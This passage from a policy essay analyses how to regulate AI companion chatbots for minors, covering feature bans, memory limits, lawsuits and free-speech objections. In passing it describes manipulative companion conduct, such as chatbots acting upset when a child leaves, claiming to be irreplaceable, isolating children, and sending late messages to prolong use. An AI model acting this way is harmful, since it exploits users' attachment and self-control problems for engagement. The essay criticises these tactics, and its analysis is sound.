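The British government chose a narrower target in June 2026, when it announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, objects that teenagers mostly confide in ChatGPT and do not treat it as a romantic partner. The objection is strong, and Agarwal and colleagues' findings on coaches and guardians support it.

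### Three features that each add fifteen minutes

The three models predict different effects from a ban on features. Suppose a maker can add one of three features to the companion that Users A, B and C talk to. The first makes every hour of chat worth 0.25 more, perhaps because the character becomes funnier. The second moves 0.5 of each hour's reward from the next day to the same night, as when a character sends a promised story at once instead of in the morning. The third is a series of late messages that raises C's chance of a hot evening from one in eight to one in four. The table shows how each feature changes a user's average time and well-being per night.

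| Feature | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conversation | +15 minutes, gains 0.41 | +15 minutes, gains 0.28 | +11 minutes, gains 0.40 |
| Reward moved from tomorrow to tonight | No change | +15 minutes, loses 0.09 | No change |
| Late messages | No change | No change | +15 minutes, loses 0.25 |

The case for a ban is strongest under the cue-triggered model. Removing the late messages helps C and doesn't harm A or B unless they enjoy the messages. Under present bias, a ban helps B if the banned feature brings a reward forward. B values a reward tomorrow half as much as the same reward tonight, so moving it to tonight makes B stay longer without changing the total reward.

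In the rational addiction model, a feature lengthens use because people value it, and a ban takes that value away. The warmth of a simulated relationship may be most of what A wants from a companion. A regulator who banned everything that increased engagement would also remove the better conversation and make all three users worse off.

### Would users want the feature gone?

A provider that saw only the extra fifteen minutes could not tell a harmful feature from an enjoyable one. Allcott and colleagues' criterion separates them by whether users choosing in advance would want the feature. Aware users would keep the better conversation. B would reject the earlier reward, and C would reject the late messages.

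A provider could run a two-stage test of whether a feature exploits a self-control problem. It would first give the feature to a random half of users for several weeks and record whether they chatted for longer than the other half. Then it would ask all users each morning whether they wanted the feature that evening, and act on their answers. Offering small payments for one choice or the other would show how strongly they felt. If the feature lengthened use and most users declined it, the provider would have good evidence of such exploitation.

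A simple version of this test would not work for naive users, because they would see no reason to switch the feature off. The provider would first have to show them how much their use on recent evenings had differed from their plans.

Users will also disagree about which features they want. If 30% want a feature gone and 70% enjoy it, a ban hurts the majority. Turning the feature off by default and letting users request it a day ahead would serve both groups better, at least among adults.

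The French survey comes closest to the right question by asking teenagers whether they spend more time on a tool than they would like. Among those who used AI companions, 59% said they did, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. Galissaire rightly warns against reading this as addiction. Across all the tools in the survey, 92% of teenage AI users said this about at least one, so many of the answers probably reflect mild regret. The question also concerns whole products, and a teenager who wants to spend less time with a character may still want the character to be kind.

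The criterion is weakest for children, the only group Article 14 is meant to protect. Older teenagers' choices deserve some weight, but for younger children a regulator would also need evidence about sleep, schoolwork and friendships.

The criterion also covers less than the law does. A lonely teenager could gradually stop seeing friends without chatting for longer than planned, and Article 14 might well treat this as emotional dependency. The Commission therefore needs a second argument for intervening, such as a child's interest in learning to get on with other people. That argument is reasonable, but it needs separate support because evidence of overuse does not support it.

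### What "likely to create" dependency could mean

Roeingh calls the line between attachment and dependency the Act's toughest problem. A child may confide in a companion and find comfort without harm. Roeingh's warning signs are a chatbot acting upset when the child leaves, presenting itself as irreplaceable or drawing the child away from other people. A tester could look for all three in transcripts.

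The word "likely" is harder to interpret. In Kirk and colleagues' trial with adults, about 25% of people with friendly chatbots came to want AI more while liking it less, compared with about 21% of those with cold ones. A friendly manner would easily comply if "likely" means more likely than not, but ordinary warmth could break the law if any increase in the risk is enough. The final text or official guidance should state how large an effect counts, or cautious companies will make their chatbots colder than the evidence justifies.

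Companies could also struggle to find out in time whether a design causes dependency. *Supplementary Report*, published in 2026 by Virginia's Division of Legislative Services, covers AI chatbots and finds little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the population. It also notes the lack of independent safety testing, which partly explains the shortage of evidence. A month-long trial before release would help, but it could miss a dependency that takes a year to form.

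Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) suggests recalls as an alternative to bans, and notes that drugs and medical devices must be shown to be safe before they are sold. A recall suits harms that develop slowly because regulators can act on what happens after release. It should remove the harmful feature and, where possible, keep the character, to spare children the kind of grief that followed GPT-4o's removal.

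Roeingh sees another gap in Article 14, which does not expressly mention how companies train their models. Training can greatly lengthen conversations, as it did at Chai Research. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the article covers a system's behaviour as well as its features, so a clingy chatbot would be in breach whether someone wrote its lines or training produced them.

Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that Article 9 lists designs that encourage compulsive use, including notifications meant to pull minors back and threats that they will lose benefits if they stay away. The list applies to social media and video platforms. If Article 14 does not already cover the same tactics in companions, extending the list to companions would help someone like C more than debating what counts as a relationship.

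### The memory rule

The Act restricts memory on the grounds that stored conversations let a system build up sensitive information about a child and reinforce harmful patterns. A character that remembers yesterday's argument can also seem to know the child, and users may stay partly because a rival app would lack that history. But the best trial so far found that memory did not make adults like a chatbot more, so the rule may reduce attachment less than its supporters hope.

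Memory can also protect a child. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next. A chatbot with no record of the first conversation might treat a vague remark as ordinary tiredness. The safety exception is meant for this case, but the system has to keep and analyse a child's chats to identify which parts matter for safety. The rule would then limit what the character can bring up more than what the company stores.

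One solution would be for the company to keep a short safety record separate from the character and delete it after a fixed period. The record could show that a child had talked about self-harm, and the system could use it to change how it responds to later messages, but the character could not use it to claim it had been worrying all day. This would preserve the most important use of memory but not the everyday ones, such as remembering that a child's mother has died so that it doesn't ask how she is.

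The rule's effect also depends heavily on who can change the default and how quickly. It is a real limit if restoring memory requires a parent or takes effect the next day, but it adds little more than an extra screen if a child can restore it with one tap.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

Court rulings on addictive design have gone furthest in cases about social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found negligence and awarded $6 million in damages to a young woman who said that the design of social media had addicted her as a child. The verdict shows that a jury can accept such a claim, but it does not bind other courts or later juries.

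European regulators are pursuing a similar theory. The Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and its recommendation system, as Galissaire reports.

The leading case against a companion maker is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle this case and several brought by other families. Because of the settlements, no jury decided in those cases whether the app's design caused the harm.

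Makers of general-purpose assistants face similar claims. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his death. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026) cites further suits, announced in November 2025, that allege emotional manipulation by ChatGPT. It also offers American states a model law against features reasonably likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors.

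In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companions and make money from engagement. The order was part of an inquiry, and the commission did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI over harm to children.

### What a claimant has to prove

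In an American negligence case, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a real injury. A design defect claim concerns the product itself, and often depends on whether a safer version was practical. A failure-to-warn claim is about whether the company should have told users about a danger.

A heavy user who resembles A has little to sue over, because A knew the drawbacks and judged the evenings worth it. But if the company hid what it knew, and A underestimated the harm as a result, the natural claim would be failure to warn.

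A claimant who resembles B has a better case on fault, because companies have known for decades that people break their own plans. The evidence would be stronger still if the company kept a feature after internal tests showed that users wanted it gone. The company would argue that B knew what time it was and carried on. That argument has some force against an aware adult who turned down an effective limit, much less against a naive user, and hardly any against a child.

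C's case against the company is strongest if the company sent the cue. Records might show that the company messaged C at 11.40 pm, on an evening when C had planned to sleep, and that a three-hour session began at 11.42. It makes little sense to blame C for staying while in hot mode, though a court might still ask why C kept the phone by the bed. If the cue was an argument with a parent, which the company did not cause, C would have to show that the companion's design made the evening worse.

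Causation is likely to be the main difficulty. Courts commonly ask whether the claimant's account is more likely than not to be true. Suppose the 25% and 21% from Kirk and colleagues' trial were injury rates. Friendliness would then account for only 4 in every 25 injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular one would be about 16%. To succeed on statistics alone, a claimant would have to show that a feature more than doubled the risk.

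Individual evidence can show that a companion's design caused a user's injury. The companion's records contain the whole relationship, including what the character said when the user tried to leave, and few tobacco cases had anything comparable. Some American courts also require only that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, so a claim can succeed even if depression or bullying contributed. That standard is fairer to vulnerable people, but it makes it easier to blame a chatbot for distress that led someone to use it.

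### Damages as a price on harmful features

Damages can work as a price. If a company had to pay C 0.25 for every night its late messages did that much harm, it would stop sending them unless they earned more than that. Unlike a fee on every hour of chat, damages would not affect A's evenings.

Liability puts the right price on harm only if injured people usually recover their losses. If only one in 50 does, and the company pays damages equal to that person's harm, it pays a fiftieth of what it should. Damages would have to be 50 times the harm to correct this, which is one argument for punitive damages. Courts are also poorly suited to small losses. Nobody will hire a lawyer over B's extra half hour, even if millions of people lose that much time every night.

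The effect of an award also depends on the company's size. Meta earns $6 million in less than half an hour, so an award of that amount would affect it mainly by changing the value of other claims. For Character.AI, with 12 million monthly users, one such award a year would cost about 4 cents per user a month, against income of 44 cents. Eleven would exceed its yearly income at the August 2026 rate. Stanciuc reports that fines under the KIDS Act could reach 6%, presumably of annual turnover, which for Character.AI would have been about $3.8 million.

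A company that cannot pay damages is hard to deter. A bankruptcy like Character.AI's also usually pauses private lawsuits and leaves injured users competing with other creditors. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have reason to charge more for a companion that pleads with children to stay. Large companies, by contrast, might withdraw companions altogether to avoid being sued. People like A would then lose something they value, and nobody could sue over that loss.

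### Industry and free speech objections

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) warns of moral panic and of conflicting rules from nearly 100 state bills. Its publisher, a think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The worry about conflicting rules is fair, and a single federal law would deal with it. Parental controls work less well when parents underestimate how often their children use AI. Waiting for documented harm also puts the burden of proof on the wrong people, since companies hold the usage records and could run the experiments.

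Civil liberties groups are concerned instead that such laws limit families' choices. The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposes a proposed federal law for the reason given in the title of Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. A family might have good reasons to let a bereaved 15-year-old keep a companion that remembers their conversations. Rules that let a parent and an older teenager restore a feature together would meet much of this objection, but would do little for a child whose parents pay no attention.

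In the United States, companies also argue that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot says and the user's right to read it. The judge in *Garcia* declined to accept at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech, which left the question open. The argument is strongest against rules about content. A law that forbids a character to express sadness or give an opinion restricts particular words, much as a rule about dialogue in a novel would. Limits on when a company may send notifications, or on its use of a child's private messages, are probably easier to defend because they have less to do with ideas. They also target the cues in the cue-triggered model more directly. New York's list contains both kinds of rule, so parts of it could survive a challenge that defeats the rest.

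Adults also have a reason to object, because the KIDS Act's duties would apply unless a provider had established that a user was over 18. Brinsa describes the same approach in New York. A lonely adult who did not want to show an identity document or have their age estimated would get a companion that forgot every conversation. Age checks that confirm only that someone is an adult, without passing on a name, would reduce this problem. Such checks matter more here than on most websites because few people would want their legal name attached to what they tell a companion.
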